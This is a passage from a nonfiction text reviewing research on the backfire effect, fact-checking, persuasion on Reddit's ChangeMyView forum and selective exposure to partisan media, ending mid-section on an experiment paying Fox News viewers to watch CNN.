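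In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2017), Wood and Porter ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people on 52 issues, chosen because backfire seemed likely. They found no correction that reliably caused it. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections produced a statistically significant improvement on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. Corrections therefore worked about as often for conservatives as for liberals, and only a little more often for moderates.

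Nyhan and Reifler then joined Wood and Porter for another experiment, on almost the same question Ruth and Omar are arguing about. They corrected a statement by Donald Trump about crime, and people's beliefs about crime became more accurate whichever candidate they supported. The result is more credible because two of the researchers had made their reputations by finding the opposite.

Guess and Coppock looked for backlash in policy opinions as well as factual beliefs. In each of three experiments, they recorded people's views in one survey, then invited them back for a second, in which they randomly assigned the information.

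The gun control experiment used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, soon after a gunman killed dozens of people at a nightclub in Orlando and while the country was arguing about guns. Participants saw graphs from an invented study showing that gun laws reduce deaths and assaults, graphs showing the reverse, or no graphs. Their views on specific gun policies hardly changed. However, among people who initially favoured stricter laws, the graphs showing that gun laws increase deaths and assaults lowered support by about 7 percentage points, even though these people had the most reason to reject that evidence.

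In the minimum wage experiment, 1,169 people each watched two short videos. Most saw two in favour of a higher minimum wage, two against, or one of each, and a few saw videos that took no position. Compared with seeing one of each, seeing two videos in favour raised the minimum wage people wanted by about 60 cents an hour among opponents of an increase and $1.40 among supporters. Seeing two videos against lowered it by 70 cents among opponents and $1.70 among supporters.

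The last experiment repeated the 1979 study with a corrected design. Guess and Coppock updated the original materials and varied whether people read two studies in favour of the death penalty, two against, two inconclusive ones or a mixture. They also asked people for their position directly. According to the *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, 686 people took part. People who read two studies finding that executions reduce crime rated their belief in deterrence about 1 point higher on a 7-point scale than people who read two finding that executions increase it. This held for both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Support for the death penalty was also higher, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents.

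Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the evidence, and the one exception was tiny. Eleven were statistically significant. Because the estimates come from the same people answering related questions, they are weaker evidence than 24 separate experiments would be. In the minimum wage and death penalty experiments, the effects were weaker after ten days but still there.

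### What is left of the backfire effect

Swire-Thompson and colleagues reviewed the published cases of backfire and found almost all of them in subgroups, such as Republicans with a high interest in politics or people who were especially worried about vaccine side effects. A researcher who checks enough subgroups will find an effect in one of them by chance. Researchers also measured belief poorly, using a single question in 81% of the cases. Backfire appeared with 37% of single-question measures but only 8% of those that combined several questions.

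A follow-up study supported the suspicion that noise was causing the apparent backfire. In *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability*, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) found more apparent backfire on questions that people answered less consistently.

Another version of the theory is about familiarity rather than politics. Saying that apricot seeds don't cure cancer means mentioning apricot seeds and curing cancer, and people tend to believe what sounds familiar, so a correction could strengthen belief in the myth. The idea came from an unpublished experiment with a flyer about flu vaccines, which other researchers failed to replicate. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* describes a more recent failure to find the effect, in which the researchers measured beliefs before the correction, straight afterwards and a week later, using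 several questions for each belief. Some experiments that Swire-Thompson and colleagues review found that repeating the myth just before the correction helped, so the usual advice to avoid repeating a myth while correcting it may even be wrong.

Nyhan now calls backfire effects "extremely rare in practice", which is a fair summary. Rare doesn't mean impossible, and there are a few places where one might still look:

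- **New audiences.** A correction can introduce people to a false claim that they had never heard. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* found signs of this in its first experiment, after a delay of a week, but its three experiments together gave evidence against it.
- **Vaccines.** Nyhan and Reifler twice found that correcting myths about vaccines made the most wary people less willing to vaccinate. A later researcher used the same methods and found nothing.
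- **Hostile arguments.** Guess and Coppock's participants read calm summaries of research. Guess and Coppock speculate that people might move apart where opponents routinely insult each other, because they would learn to distrust anything from the other side.
- **Individuals hidden in an average.** If 80 people in a hundred move 5 points towards the evidence and 20 move 5 points away from it, the average is still a 3-point move towards it.

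Backlash among a hidden minority would usually make opinions more spread out. Guess and Coppock found no sign of that in the gun control and death penalty experiments. They found some extra spread in the minimum wage experiment, but that could be because the videos moved some people further than others.

### Moving in parallel

Coppock argues that people on both sides of an issue can accept the same evidence and still disagree because their views move in parallel. Supporters and opponents of a policy start far apart, and a message shifts both groups in the same direction by a similar, small amount, so the gap between them stays about the same.

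Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby tested this with a newspaper column in which Rand Paul, a Republican senator running for president, argued for replacing the American tax code with a flat tax of 14.5%. The researchers randomly chose who would read the column, then asked everyone to rate a flat tax from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favour). They ran the experiment on 860 people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and on 518 policy professionals, such as congressional staff, journalists and lawyers.

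| Group | Effect of the column (points on a 7-point scale) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans on Mechanical Turk | 1.13 | 0.20 |
| Democrats on Mechanical Turk | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Republican policy professionals | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Democratic policy professionals | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Every group moved towards the flat tax, although chance alone could explain the last result. On a scale from 0 to 100, the two effects on Mechanical Turk would be about 19 and 9 points.

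"Parallel" overstates how similar these shifts were, because Republicans on Mechanical Turk moved about twice as far as Democrats. The difference of 0.59 points is more than twice its standard error, so it probably isn't chance. Republicans may have moved further partly because the column identified Paul as a Republican. Coppock separates persuasive information from group cues, such as news about which party supports a bill, because cues often push the two parties in opposite directions. He accepts that real messages can contain both.

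Coppock distinguishes two versions of his claim. The strong version, that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, is easy to disprove, as the flat tax results suggest. The weaker version, that information doesn't move some groups towards its position and others away from it, held in all the experiments in the book. The weaker version is the important one for online arguments, because it means that Ruth can move an opponent a little by giving reasons, though the two of them may not end up closer together. On Mechanical Turk, the column persuaded both parties but left them further apart than before.

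The usual effect in this research is smaller than the flat tax column's. Coppock puts it at about 5 percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, for a column, a video advertisement or a summary of a scientific finding. A third to a half of that typically remains after ten days. In the only experiment that followed people for 30 days, the effect had shrunk by day 10 and then held steady. The flat tax column's effect lasted better than usual on Mechanical Turk, where 80% of it remained after ten days among Republicans and 58% among Democrats. Less than half remained among the professionals.

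### Fact-checks and how long they last

Most of these experiments took place in the United States, where the parties are unusually far apart. To see whether corrections work elsewhere, Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, worked with fact-checking organisations in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They tested 22 fact-checks, randomly assigning participants to see fact-checks or not. The experiments ran in September and October 2020 (George Washington University, *Fact Checks Curtail Misinformation Beliefs*). The false claims included that salt water kills Covid-19 and that the world is cooling (IDDP, George Washington University, *Is there something WEIRD about fact-checking?*).

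The fact-checks reduced false beliefs in all four countries, by at least 0.59 points on a 5-point scale on average, or about 15 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Reading the false claim without a fact-check raised belief in it by less than 0.07 points on the 5-point scale. The results differed little between countries. Wood says in IET's *Fact checking shown to be highly effective in four country study* that the pair found no evidence of backfire in any of the countries.

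Porter and Wood could still detect most of the effects more than two weeks later, so participants were not just repeating what they had read a minute earlier. This is consistent with the fading in Coppock's experiments, because an effect can shrink a lot and still be detectable.

A political rumour can last much longer than two weeks. Nyhan's example is the claim that Barack Obama was born outside the United States. When Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, the share of Americans who believed he was born in the country rose at once, but by 2012 it had fallen back to its earlier level. Nyhan's explanation is that people hear a correction once or twice but hear the false claim repeatedly from politicians and commentators they trust. In an experiment, participants hear the false claim again between the correction and the follow-up survey only if they happen to come across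 it in their own lives.

This also explains how corrections can work yet barely change public opinion. In 2015, twelve years after the invasion of Iraq, 42% of Americans still believed that American troops had found weapons of mass destruction there.

### Short corrections from other users

Corrections on a forum or social network are usually a sentence or two from a stranger, while a professional fact-check can run to a page and lay out its evidence. In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) tested short user corrections on 3,000 people, a thousand each in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom.

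In March 2021, the participants looked at nine real Facebook posts about Covid-19, six of them false. A third saw the posts without comments. Another third saw four of the false posts with a short user comment under each saying the claim was untrue. The rest saw the same comments with a link to a fact-check by a news organisation such as the BBC or Reuters. Everyone then rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 3.

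| Country | Change in belief, comment only | Change in belief, comment with link |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Brazil | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| India | −0.08 | −0.16 |

Only the largest of these changes, for comments with a link in India, was statistically significant. The effects on willingness to share the posts were about as small. The comments also had no clear effect on belief in the uncorrected posts, so they didn't make people more sceptical in general or lead them to doubt true information.

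Across the three countries, the link lowered belief by only a further 0.05 points, which could be chance. Participants couldn't click on it, but its preview showed the fact-check's headline and the name of the news organisation, so they knew that a well-known outlet had rejected the claim. Altay and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which corrections by the World Health Organization and by anonymous Facebook users had similar effects. Both results are some evidence against the idea that distrust of strangers is the main limit on how well corrections work, since a respected name should then have helped more.

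Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the effects in the table range from under 1 point to about 5, compared with roughly 15 for the fact-checks in Porter and Wood's experiments. This comparison is rough because the claims and participants were different. Participants in the United Kingdom also had little false belief to correct. Their 0.07-point drop was 8.2% of the control group's rating, so that rating was only about 0.85, below "not very accurate". But the effects were also small in Brazil and India, where the starting ratings were nearly 1.5.

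A likely reason is that the comments were little more than denials. Altay and colleagues agree that longer corrections might have worked better, but they didn't test any.

### Who still resists

In several recent studies, researchers have examined who resists evidence and on what subjects, rather than whether facts backfire. In *Facts Won't Save Us*, Kossowska and Knorr (2026), psychologists at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, describe experiments in which Poles read strong arguments against their own positions on political subjects, such as abortion and immigration, and on non-political ones. People near the political centre changed their views the most, and those on the far left and far right changed theirs less. All groups changed their views less on political subjects than on others. A control group that did an unrelated task instead of reading hardly changed its views.

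Kossowska and Knorr think that political beliefs are part of people's identities. When their team scanned the brains of strongly left-wing participants, those who most resisted political arguments had more activity in a region associated with thinking about oneself. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that they were defending themselves. Arithmetic could also explain some of the resistance among people with extreme views. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises someone's confidence in a claim from 50% to 80%, but from 5% to only 17%. Firm believers would therefore seem more rigid even if they weighed evidence the same way as everyone else. The arithmetic doesn't as easily explain why the same participants changed their beliefs more readily on nonpolitical subjects.

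*Evidence resistance in polarized information environments* separates belief in a claim from trust in its source. In two experiments with 735 people, participants judged political headlines from a reliable and an unreliable outlet, saw a fact-check after each one, and judged it again. Their beliefs about the headlines changed nearly as Bayes' rule requires, though less so when the content was politically charged. Their trust in the outlets was harder to shift, especially when an outlet had a party label or the fact-check went against their politics. Someone may therefore accept that a story was false and still believe the next one from the same outlet, which would help explain why corrections don't add up over time.

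People on the political extremes changed their views less than others did, but their views didn't shift in the opposite direction, so these results aren't evidence of a backfire effect. *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers' false beliefs?*, a study of Chinese university students, likewise found that fact-checks failed to correct some readers' beliefs but didn't make those beliefs less accurate.

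### What happens when nobody has to look

Participants in all these experiments had to go past the correction to finish the survey, and they had no reason to close the page when the argument went against their views. We can therefore learn a good deal from the results about people's willingness to revise their beliefs, but almost nothing about whether they would choose to engage with an opposing argument.

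The questions also direct people's attention. Altay and colleagues point out that someone who has just rated a post's accuracy is thinking about accuracy, which few people do while scrolling. Participants might also try to please the researchers, although Guess and Coppock cite several studies that looked for this in online surveys and found little of it. People sometimes give the answer that supports their party instead of the one they believe. Nyhan reports that partisan gaps on factual questions shrink when researchers pay for correct answers, but only modestly on the most prominent disputes, so most false beliefs about those disputes seem to be sincere.

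Outside experiments, the people who most need a correction seldom see it. Nyhan describes Americans' web-browsing data from the weeks before the 2016 election. Of the people who read an article from an untrustworthy website that fact-checkers had examined, only 3% also read the fact-check. If the fact-check lowered false belief among that 3% by 15 points, as fact-checks did in Porter and Wood's experiments, average false belief across the whole audience would fall by less than half a point. The actual drop may be even smaller, because people who look for a fact-check probably had doubts already.

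## Records of arguments on internet forums

Unlike paid study participants, forum users choose what to read and can leave whenever they like. Researchers can collect millions of forum arguments, but on most forums they can't tell which ones worked, because a user who stops replying may have been persuaded or may have lost interest. ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit, is an exception because its members publicly mark the replies that changed their view.

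### How ChangeMyView works

Kal Turnbull started the Reddit forum Change My View in 2013, when he was 17 and living in Scotland, after noticing that his friends all thought alike. Someone posts a view, and other members argue against it. *Change My View On Reddit Helps People Challenge Their Own Opinions* (Malone, 2017) describes Liz Weeks, who had offended her mother by telling her that cash was the most useful present she could give. Weeks turned to the forum because she thought she might be wrong.

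*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) describes the rules of Reddit's ChangeMyView forum. People who submit a view, called original posters, must accept that they may be wrong or want help changing their view. They must explain their reasons in at least 500 characters and answer challengers promptly. Moderators forbid low-effort replies, such as a link with no argument. When a reply changes the original poster's view, the poster responds with a delta (Δ) and explains how and why. A program called DeltaBot confirms the delta and keeps a leaderboard. Other members should also award a delta when a reply changes their view, according to The Next Web (2019), but Tan and colleagues counted only the original posters' deltas.

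These rules remove several obstacles facing the stranger who posts crime figures under Ruth's comment. On ChangeMyView, Ruth would have asked for the argument and said she was willing to revise her view. The stranger would also know her reasons and could answer them. Conceding is easier too. Boing Boing's *Change My View* (2018) quotes Brett Johnson, one of the forum's top scorers, who says it is the first place he has found where people can change their minds without seeming weak. If strangers seldom persuade each other on ChangeMyView, they probably do so even less often elsewhere.

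### How often posters change their view

Tan and colleagues analysed 20,626 discussions from January 2013 to August 2015, before University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on the forum. To make sure someone had made an effort, they focused on discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and at least one from the poster. In about 70% of these, the poster awarded no delta.

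The 30% success rate is the combined result of everyone who argued with the poster. In *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild*, Na and DeDeo (2022) found that about 1% of 5.8 million replies on the forum had earned a delta. The two figures are compatible because a discussion has about 50 comments on average. If each comment had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. The real share is lower partly because some discussions produce several deltas.

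The 1% figure slightly understates challengers' success, since many comments come from the poster or from challengers talking to each other. *Storytelling in Argumentative Discussions* (Nabhani, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2025) used the same records as Tan and colleagues, and its totals work out to one delta for about every 42 people who joined a discussion. So a stranger who joins in has perhaps a 2% or 3% chance of changing someone's mind, even on a forum where posters ask others to change their minds.

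Early challengers succeed more often. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were about three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. Tan and colleagues found the same advantage among people arguing on the forum for the first time, which suggests that the pattern is not only due to experienced members replying sooner. By the time later challengers reply, someone may have already made the best points, or the poster may have stopped reading.

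Posters were also more likely to change their view when more people challenged them, though each extra challenger added less. Variety seems to matter more than the number of challengers. When Tan and colleagues compared branches of a discussion with the same number of replies, those with a single challenger succeeded more often than those with several.

Some back-and-forth with the poster was associated with success, but a challenger who had replied five times had almost no chance. In the 129 cases where a challenger replied six times or more, nobody earned a delta. Persistence doesn't necessarily hurt, since posters who are going to concede probably do so early, which leaves the stubborn ones in the long exchanges. *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit’s r/ChangeMyView* reports that the most successful persuaders engage in more back-and-forth than equally active members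 do. Still, the records give little reason to hope that a good argument will win if the exchange goes on long enough.

### Which replies succeed

To study wording, Tan and colleagues paired each successful reply with the unsuccessful reply to the same post that had the most similar vocabulary. They measured similarity as the number of distinct words the two replies shared, divided by the number of distinct words in both combined, ignoring very common words. Two replies with similar vocabulary probably make similar points, so a difference in their success is more likely to come from how they express those points.

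The successful replies were longer, had more links, used calmer words and hedged more, with phrases like "it could be the case". Links were still associated with success after the researchers cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one. The best predictor of success was using relatively few of the original poster's content words, the words that carry the subject matter. Such replies likely succeeded because they raised something the poster hadn't considered.

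One poster argued that people should be free to drive at any speed as long as they weren't reckless. One challenger asked who would decide what counted as reckless, and how courts and insurers would assign blame after a crash. Another asked the poster to imagine drivers doing 35 and 65 miles an hour on the same road, and said that speed limits let people know what to expect from each other. The second challenger earned the delta, which marks a changed view. Neither reply contained a link or a statistic, so the poster changed his view because of a consideration he could have thought of himself.

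These patterns are real but weak. Tan and colleagues set aside 807 pairs to test their predictions. Measures of overlap with the original post identified the successful reply 65% of the time, compared with about 60% for choosing the longer reply and 50% for guessing. Frequent arguers had a higher success rate, but it didn't rise as they gained experience, so they may have been better from the start.

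### Evidence, moral questions and stories

Priniski and Horne (2018), in *Attitude Change on Reddit’s Change My View*, looked more directly at whether facts help. They collected 500 of the forum's top discussions, which typically had about 400 comments and two deltas, and measured evidence by counting links and statistical terms such as "data" and "%". Discussions with more evidence had more deltas. In the leaderboard study, top persuaders also cited more outside evidence than equally active members.

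Replies with links may persuade more often for other reasons, though. Someone who looks up a source probably writes a more careful reply in other ways, and questions that facts can settle attract more links. The links were not assigned at random, and Tan and colleagues say that their own findings are not causal. Later experiments address part of this problem. In Goldwater, Wang and colleagues' *Advancing The Cognitive Science of Online Political Discourse*, Horne reports three experiments in which arguments from ChangeMyView changed beliefs at least as much as interventions that academics had designed and published in leading journals. These were probably some of the forum's better arguments, but poor arguments are still unlikely to be the whole reason posters so seldom change their view.

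If motivated reasoning is the main obstacle, people should resist arguments about politics and morality much more than other arguments. Priniski and Horne compared discussions of social and moral issues with discussions of lighter subjects, such as whether thank-you cards are a waste of money. The social and moral discussions contained about 28% more links. They had about 12% fewer replies that earned a delta, but the plausible range is from 24% fewer to 2% more, so there may be no difference per discussion. They also drew about 30% more comments, so the share of comments that earned a delta was roughly a third lower.

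One might expect a larger gap if motivated reasoning were strong. But the comparison only covers people who felt able to put their view up for debate. People who would lose friends by changing their mind about abortion are unlikely to ask strangers to argue them out of it, so motivated reasoning could be common among the people it leaves out.

Nabhani and colleagues used software that detects storytelling to test whether stories persuade people on the forum. Comments containing a story earned a delta 1.11% of the time, compared with 1.01% for the rest, a trivial difference. In discussions where someone earned a delta, the successful members used slightly less storytelling than the others. In psychologists' experiments, however, people absorbed in a story argued back less, which suggests that stories might work where facts fail.

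Na and DeDeo found that replies based on personal experience did relatively well, which seems to conflict with this. But they identified such replies partly by phrases about how things sound or look to the writer, which can appear in replies that tell no story. They also found that people who repeatedly persuaded others usually argued impersonally, from concrete causes, examples and likelihoods. An anecdote may suit a particular poster without being a good general strategy.

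### Can anyone spot an open mind?

All the posters had declared themselves open to persuasion, but most didn't change their view. Tan and colleagues compared how the two groups wrote. Those who later awarded a delta said "I" more often and "we" less often, and used calmer language. Resistant posters more often used decisive words such as "certain" and "nothing".

These clues were of little practical use. In a small pilot study, people read pairs of posts, one by a poster who changed her view and one by a poster who didn't, and guessed which was which. They were right half the time, no better than chance. The researchers' statistical model did only slightly better, with a 54% chance of ranking a randomly chosen persuadable poster above a randomly chosen resistant one.

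People may be bad at describing their own openness, in which case a stated willingness to revise their views means little. Alternatively, whether a poster changes their mind may depend mostly on who happens to reply, which neither the human judges nor the model could know from the original post. The results on the number of challengers fit the second explanation, since more challengers means a better chance that one of them has the right argument, but nobody has separated the two.

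### How much a delta means

Priniski and Horne note that members may award a delta even if they have only partially changed their mind. Omar, whose belief that crime fell went from 10% to 31%, could have awarded one and still thought that crime probably rose. Another poster might award the same delta after going from 10% to 90%.

In *On the Relation between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit*, Petruzzellis, Bonchi and colleagues followed about 29,000 people who had posted political or social views on ChangeMyView. They recorded which of 51 other Reddit communities these people commented in during the year before and the year after. Overall, posters who awarded a delta were no more likely to join or leave these communities than posters who didn't. Seven communities were exceptions, most of them satirical. One was a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, which posters who had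 awarded a delta were about 20% more likely to leave.

Posting on ChangeMyView at all was more strongly associated with moving between communities than awarding a delta was. People who posted there had about 50% higher odds of moving than similar users of a general question-and-answer forum. Perhaps people post a view when they are already becoming interested in something new or having doubts. Where people comment is also a crude measure of whether their views have changed, because someone can change her mind about one tax and go on talking to the same people.

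Deltas can also miss real changes of mind. Posters may be unwilling to concede in public, even on a forum that rewards it. Robert Siegel, the radio host who introduced Malone's report, pointed out that people who change their views can get called wishy-washy or flip-floppers. A poster might also be persuaded a week later, while thinking the argument over, and never return to say so. No one knows how many changes go unrecorded. Priniski and Horne suggest surveying Reddit users to find out.

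The forum's selection of people probably makes its success rate higher than that of ordinary arguments, in which most people haven't asked anyone to change their view. The forum attracts people who have doubts, and its moderators enforce open-mindedness. One moderator told Econlib (2015) that they remove many things at their discretion, so the records may leave out some of the most stubborn posters. The same moderator said that many posters aren't regulars, which is some evidence that the deltas don't all come from a small group of people who enjoy changing their minds.

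### Arguing for the audience

The stranger who posts crime figures under Ruth's comment may not care whether she gives in. If 500 people read the thread without commenting, and one in fifty changes their mind because of the figures, the stranger has persuaded ten people, but a researcher who checked only whether Ruth conceded would record a failure.

Persuading Ruth and winning over onlookers may take different arguments. To persuade her, the stranger has to answer her own reasons and let her back down without embarrassment. Onlookers need neither, and might enjoy seeing her weakest point mocked. Mocking her could therefore be sensible if the stranger wants to win over onlookers, even though Ruth will probably refuse to change her mind.

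Na and DeDeo found that replies that mainly disputed the relevance of a point, or accused the other person of making assumptions, were 42% less likely to earn a delta than replies based on causes and examples. The differences between types of argument were similar but less consistent for upvotes, which any reader can give. This is limited evidence that posters and onlookers like roughly the same types of argument, though not to the same degree. However, upvotes are a poor guide to persuasion, because people can upvote a reply that says what they already believed.

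Surveys are the main source of evidence about silent readers. In Pew Research Center's July 2020 survey of 10,211 adults (*23% of users in U.S. say social media led them to change*), 23% of American social media users said something they saw on social media in the past year had changed their view on a political or social issue, up from 15% in 2018. The share was 34% among users under 30 and 13% among those aged 65 and over. None of the people Pew quotes describes losing an argument, and most describe reading posts or articles.

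Social media doesn't always change people's views in the direction that posters want. In an earlier Pew survey, 20% of respondents had changed their stance on an issue because of social media, in most cases by becoming more negative (Fortune, 2016). In the 2020 survey, some people had come to support Black Lives Matter and others had turned against it.

The Rainey Center's *Young voters get their politics from creators* (2026) asked 1,017 American voters about online creators they had first followed for something non-political, such as cooking or fitness. Only 13% said such a creator had ever changed their mind about a political or social issue, and 72% said none had.

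All these figures depend on people knowing whether and why they changed their views, and the 1979 death penalty experiment gave good reason to doubt that they do. Pew also asked its question during the pandemic and a national argument about policing, so some people may have credited social media with changes that the news would have caused anyway.

Even if the 23% figure is accurate, almost every post could still fail to change the view of the user who sees it. If a typical user sees ten political posts a day, or 3,650 a year, and each has about a 1 in 14,000 chance of changing that user's view, 23% of users would report at least one change over the year.

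Most of those posts probably don't come from opponents either. In Pew Research Center's *42% of social media users say the sites are important for them* (2025), half of users said social media was important to them for finding people who share their views. A 24-year-old man Pew quoted in 2020 began to consider voting for Trump after seeing many people he respected post what he thought were reasonable arguments.

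## Experiments in which people could refuse to listen

If people on social media mostly hear from others who agree with them, they may be turning opponents away, or opponents may seldom reach them. Survey experiments can't show which, because everyone in them reads the message. Some researchers have therefore let participants refuse the other side's arguments, and others have paid people to see those arguments for weeks in their ordinary viewing or browsing. The first design measures people's willingness to engage with opposing arguments, and the second measures willingness to revise among those who would have avoided the arguments without the payment.

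### The price of not listening

Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017), in *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure*, offered people a chance at a larger prize for reading arguments they disagreed with. In September 2015, shortly after the US Supreme Court ruled against state bans on same-sex marriage, they asked 202 Americans whether same-sex marriage should be legal everywhere. By default, each participant would read eight statements for the opposite view, answer a question about each, and enter a draw for $10. Anyone could switch to eight statements for their own side, but the prize would then be $7.

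Most of them switched (64% of the supporters of same-sex marriage and 61% of the opponents). When Frimer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 245 new people, 62% switched.

The sacrifice was small. If all 202 people were in a single draw, giving up $3 of the prize cost each of them about a cent and a half on average. The result therefore shows that most people prefer to hear their own side when it costs them almost nothing, but it is weak evidence of how much they would give up to avoid the other side. More than a third of participants read the opposing case for an extra cent or two. Some of the others may have chosen the friendly statements for reasons unrelated to politics, such as expecting them to be quicker to read. Frimer and colleagues acknowledge that they needed a comparison group choosing between neutral statements.

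In later studies, Frimer and colleagues asked people how interested they were in hearing from the other side about elections, abortion, guns and marijuana. Liberals and conservatives were about equally reluctant. Knowing more about the other side didn't account for the reluctance, so people weren't just avoiding arguments they already knew. They expected listening to be tiring and frustrating, and to harm their relationship with the speaker. Someone could have these reasons for avoiding a conversation and still be willing to follow a good argument.

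In the first study, people with extreme views were no more likely to switch than moderates. This is a little surprising, because the Polish experiments found that people on the far left and far right revised their views less than others did. Perhaps extremists don't mind reading their opponents because they don't expect to be persuaded. But a sample of 202 could also easily miss a modest difference.

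What people read online is also less one-sided than what they say they prefer. *Media Measurement Matters*, by Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues, used a month of web-browsing records from more than 3,300 American adults in early 2018. It compared those who said they would choose Fox News, a conservative television network, with those who said they would choose its liberal rival MSNBC. It scored each news site by the politics of its audience and measured how far the two groups' visits overlapped, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical habits. The overlap was 0.64. Both groups spent a lot of their time on the same big sites, and each occasionally visited the other's favourites.

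People's willingness to read news depends on its topic as well as its source. Mummolo, in *News from the Other Side*, offered partisans pairs of news items that varied in topic and source, and found that they avoided unfriendly outlets less when the topic was relevant to them. Ruth might ignore a hostile newspaper's editorial on policing but still read its report on burglaries in her street.

Some of the hostility comes from not knowing the source. *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt (2021)* combined surveys with browsing records and found that people disliked the other party's news outlets although they rarely came across them. In experiments, seeing neutral stories from those outlets softened people's opinion of them. A few harmless exchanges might also soften someone's opinion of a stranger on a forum, as they did with Phelps-Roper and her opponents on Twitter.

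### Comparing forced and chosen exposure

If an argument has little effect where people can ignore it, either the people it would have persuaded didn't hear it, or people heard it and weren't convinced. The political scientists Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson designed two experiments on partisan television to separate these explanations.

*Changing Minds or Changing Channels* (Arceneaux and Johnson, 2012) starts with the size of the audience for partisan talk shows. The four top-rated ones on American cable drew at most 7.5 million viewers a day combined in January 2012, while about 130 million people vote in national elections. Even if every viewer voted, the shows would reach fewer than 6% of the electorate on a given day.

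Arceneaux, in *Partisan Media Are Not Destroying America*, describes a 2010 experiment about President Obama's health care reform. The researchers randomly assigned people to watch a show from their own side, a show from the other side or an entertainment programme. Another group got a remote control and could switch between the shows. Liberals and conservatives ended up further apart after watching either political show than after watching entertainment. The shows had much less effect on the group with the remote control.

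Choice could have this result because fewer people watch and because those who stop watching may be the easiest to persuade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a group likes political shows, which move them by 2 points, and the other half prefers entertainment but would move by 6 points if they had to watch politics. When everyone watches, the average shift is 4 points. When people can choose, only those who like politics watch, and the average across the whole group falls to 1 point. Losing a random half of the audience would have cut the average only to 2, and the rest of the drop happens because the people who left were easier to persuade.

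To test whether real audiences behave this way, Arceneaux and Johnson ran another experiment that asked people what they wanted to watch before assigning them a show. The political shows, which were about raising taxes on the highest earners, were more persuasive to people who preferred entertainment than to people who sought out news. Arceneaux and Johnson concluded that the people most likely to be swayed by partisan news are also the most likely to avoid it.

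However, shows from the opposing side tended to harden the views that viewers already had. Arceneaux takes this as a reason to doubt that hearing the other side would make the country more moderate. The result also conflicts with the larger survey experiments, which found almost no backfire. The shows' hostile tone may explain the difference, since Arceneaux and Johnson describe hosts and guests trading insults on the livelier cable talk shows, but nobody has shown that it does.

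De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues (2019), in *Persuading the enemy*, combined the two designs and used calmer material. They asked 7,298 Americans which of three sources they would choose to read: Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network, a cooking channel. After unrelated tasks meant to make the question less fresh in people's minds, half the participants picked an article from one of the three sources and read it. The other half read an article assigned at random. The political articles were about legalising marijuana and were nearly identical, except that the Fox version opposed it and the MSNBC version supported it. The Food Network articles were about grocery shopping.

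Among the people who could choose, those who picked Fox were 16 points more conservative about marijuana, on a 0-to-100 scale, than those who picked MSNBC. Most of this gap existed before they read the articles. To measure persuasion, De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues took the people who had no choice and compared those who read the Fox article with those who read the MSNBC one.

| Source people said they preferred | Share who picked that source when free to choose | How much more conservative after reading Fox instead of MSNBC |
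|---|---|---|
| Food Network | 30% | 4 points |
| Fox News | 41% | 3.5 points |
| MSNBC | 28% | 1.8 points (could be chance) |

People who would rather have read about groceries changed their views at least as much as people who liked political news. MSNBC could also persuade Fox's audience, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that partisans are closed to the other side. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues estimate that if each audience had read the other's article, the 16-point gap between them would have shrunk to about 10 points.

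They treat this result with caution because, when free to choose, about one in six people picked a different source from the one they had named a few minutes earlier, and such people may respond differently to what they read. Among those who preferred the Food Network, the effect would be indistinguishable from zero if the opinions of people who name a source and people who pick it differed by even 1 point.

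The choice was also unusually favourable to politics, because the only entertainment on offer was one cooking channel, while the internet offers many kinds. The researchers had tried offering several kinds, but so many people chose entertainment that the study would have needed a far larger sample, and they went back to the single channel.

Wittenberg and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the people whose browsing they had recorded, using pairs of articles about charter schools and school vouchers. When they grouped people by the source they said they preferred, the opposing side's articles again seemed to move them a little. But when they grouped people by what they had actually been reading, those with a liberal news diet didn't noticeably shift after reading Fox, and those with a conservative one didn't noticeably shift after reading MSNBC. The people who moved in response to both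 sources were those who read the least news, less than 7% of the pages they visited.

The groups were small, so many of the differences between them could be due to chance. But the browsing records are a better guide to who avoids opposing views than a single question about three channels, so they are evidence against the more hopeful reading of the earlier study.

People who avoid politics therefore seem hard to persuade only because they don't see political arguments. When an argument does reach them, it persuades them at least as readily as it persuades people who seek such arguments out. People who follow the other side's news don't see the arguments either, and they are probably also harder to persuade when they do, at least with an article or two. Zaller's model predicts much the same.

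### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

An article or two may be too little for committed viewers. In 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested much longer exposure. They told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and hardly any CNN, which was much less friendly to President Trump. They wrote to these households offering a paid survey, then asked people whether they would watch a new channel for a few hours a week for pay.

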